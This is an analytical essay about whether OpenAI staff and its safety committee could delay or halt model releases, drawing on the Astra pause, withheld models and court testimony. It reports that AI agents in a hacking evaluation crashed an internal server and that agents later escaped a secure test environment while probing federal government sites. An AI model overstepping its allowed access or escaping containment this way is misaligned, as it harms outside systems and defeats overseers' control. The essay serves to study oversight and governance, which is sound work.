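Astra is a fairly clear example of a test result changing what the company did. Staff evaluated the model over a few days in early August and concluded that they could not rule out the critical level. OpenAI disclosed this within a day. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework had already committed OpenAI to a halt at that level, so staff did not have to persuade anyone that a pause was a good idea.

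In the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's technical report. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The people closest to the problem do not seem to have asked for a halt and been refused.

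OpenAI's own statements differ in emphasis. It told Fortune that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says Altman attributed the pause to an accumulation of research observations, including varying degrees of misalignment in models that were improving faster than expected, rather than to any single decisive event. But a month later, Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) described the first halt as following the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. All of these probably contributed. The attack explains why OpenAI froze some research in July, and the Astra result explains why it kept the strictest controls on that model in August.

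OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused great expense and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring alone now used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic, its main rival, did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. So competition does not always decide OpenAI's training schedule. But the pause was short. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

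One of the new rules gives staff the power to stop work when they are in doubt, which they have never had over a launch. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. By contrast, GPT-4o launched before its tests were entirely finished, according to Fortune's source.

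On 25 September OpenAI paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agents had escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend, despite improvements OpenAI had made to its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack. The company told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again.

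### Astra's release and the model OpenAI withheld

The August pause may also have delayed a launch. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But OpenAI had never published a release date for Astra, as Axios pointed out, so outsiders can't measure any delay. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI reported the model's hacking ability.

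A later launch does not necessarily mean a longer testing window. OpenAI used those four weeks to build stricter security and test its safeguards, and Apollo still got three days. The company also seems to have been writing its rules as it went. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain objected that the Preparedness Framework still specified no safeguards for a model at the critical level, although OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level.

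Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Of the six decisions, this is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a launch over safety, and a much bigger step than a week's delay. CBS News' summary doesn't identify who made the decision or which result the model failed to achieve, so the case is stronger evidence of OpenAI's willingness to hold a model back than of its staff's influence.

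By then, OpenAI had apparently dissolved Preparedness, the team at the centre of the GPT-4o story. *OpenAI Report Card* lists it among four dissolved safety teams and says it ended just before the Hugging Face attack. Its members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, but a team with its own head is better placed to object to a launch date than the same people spread across several departments.

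### Delays that came out in court

The best evidence that anyone other than an executive has moved a launch date comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said its requests for information before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript.

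Kolter had some reason to emphasise this, since the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and an active safety committee helped the company's defence. But he was under oath, and OpenAI's critics accept his testimony. They think OpenAI has kept its promise that the committee can halt releases.

He did not name the models in the quoted testimony. The open-weight model could be one of the two, or both requests could concern launches whose delays the public never knew about. It is also unclear who first raised the concern. A safety researcher may have warned the committee, or its members may have read a summary and found it insufficient.

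Even so, the committee informally delayed launches by asking questions, without having to find anything wrong with the model. A director who asks for more data before signing off is much harder to refuse than an employee who asks for another week.

### Did staff have leverage, or did leaders just see no reason to wait?

One reading of these events is that OpenAI's safety staff could influence the terms of a launch but not its date. GPT-4o fits this reading well, since staff got a fallback version, rehearsals, paid evaluators on standby and a later release for voice, but the launch date stayed 13 May. The April 2025 update also fits, because testers' doubts did not delay it.

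This reading doesn't hold for OpenAI in general, though. The open-weight model was late, GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out, and Kolter's committee delayed other releases. It doesn't even hold for the period before GPT-4o, since the same source who described Murati's refusal told Fortune that she had delayed earlier releases for the safety teams. Directors and executives did make the later decisions, and there is no public evidence that staff moved any of those dates, but one would expect the same if staff had persuaded their bosses in private.

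The opposite reading is that OpenAI kept its launch dates because nobody found anything alarming. On this view, the fallback plan shows that leaders listened, because months before any committee could delay a launch, they agreed to give up the newest version of their product if the tests went badly. GPT-4o then scored medium or low in every category, as employees had expected, so there was nothing to act on. If this reading is right, a bad enough result would change OpenAI's plans. Astra supports that prediction, since the company had a worrying result in early August and was restricting its own work within a day.

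The lack of an alarming result is weaker evidence when the dispute is over whether testers had time to find one. The teams that reportedly pleaded with Murati wanted more time to test and did not have a bad score, but a good score from a rushed week does not show that they were wrong to ask. The disputed persuasion result came to light only after the launch. The April update is also hard to explain this way, because testers reported a concern before that launch and the company went ahead anyway.

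Each reading seems right about a different kind of request. At least by 2026, a clear result in a category that OpenAI's rules covered carried far more weight than a hunch. In the only case anyone has described, staff asked for more time and didn't get it, while similar requests from the board committee have succeeded. If that's correct, the important change after GPT-4o was that OpenAI gained people with the authority to ask for more time, and staff had more influence if they could reach those people before a launch.

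The evidence on launch delays is thin and skewed in both directions. People who lose an argument about a launch date have more reason to call a reporter than people who win one, and outsiders don't notice when a model comes out ten days later than planned. Kolter's testimony suggests that such quiet delays were fairly common. Companies also announce the delays that make them look careful. Altman publicly announced the delay of the open-weight model, but the committee's formal requests became public only because Musk sued.

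The account of the May 2024 refusal comes from one anonymous source, and the explanation that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google also comes from people Fortune did not name. Most of the delays have more than one possible cause. Safety tests, a shortage of computing power, a bug or a better idea from the research team can all delay a model, and when several apply, the company can choose which to mention. Harrison Dupré reported that Murati testified under oath that Altman had misled her about a model skipping safety review, which suggests that the formal process could fail.

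The agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish annual reports, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose in the first one when and how the committee has used its power. To settle the argument about staff, the report would also have to give each delayed model's original launch date and identify who first asked for the delay.
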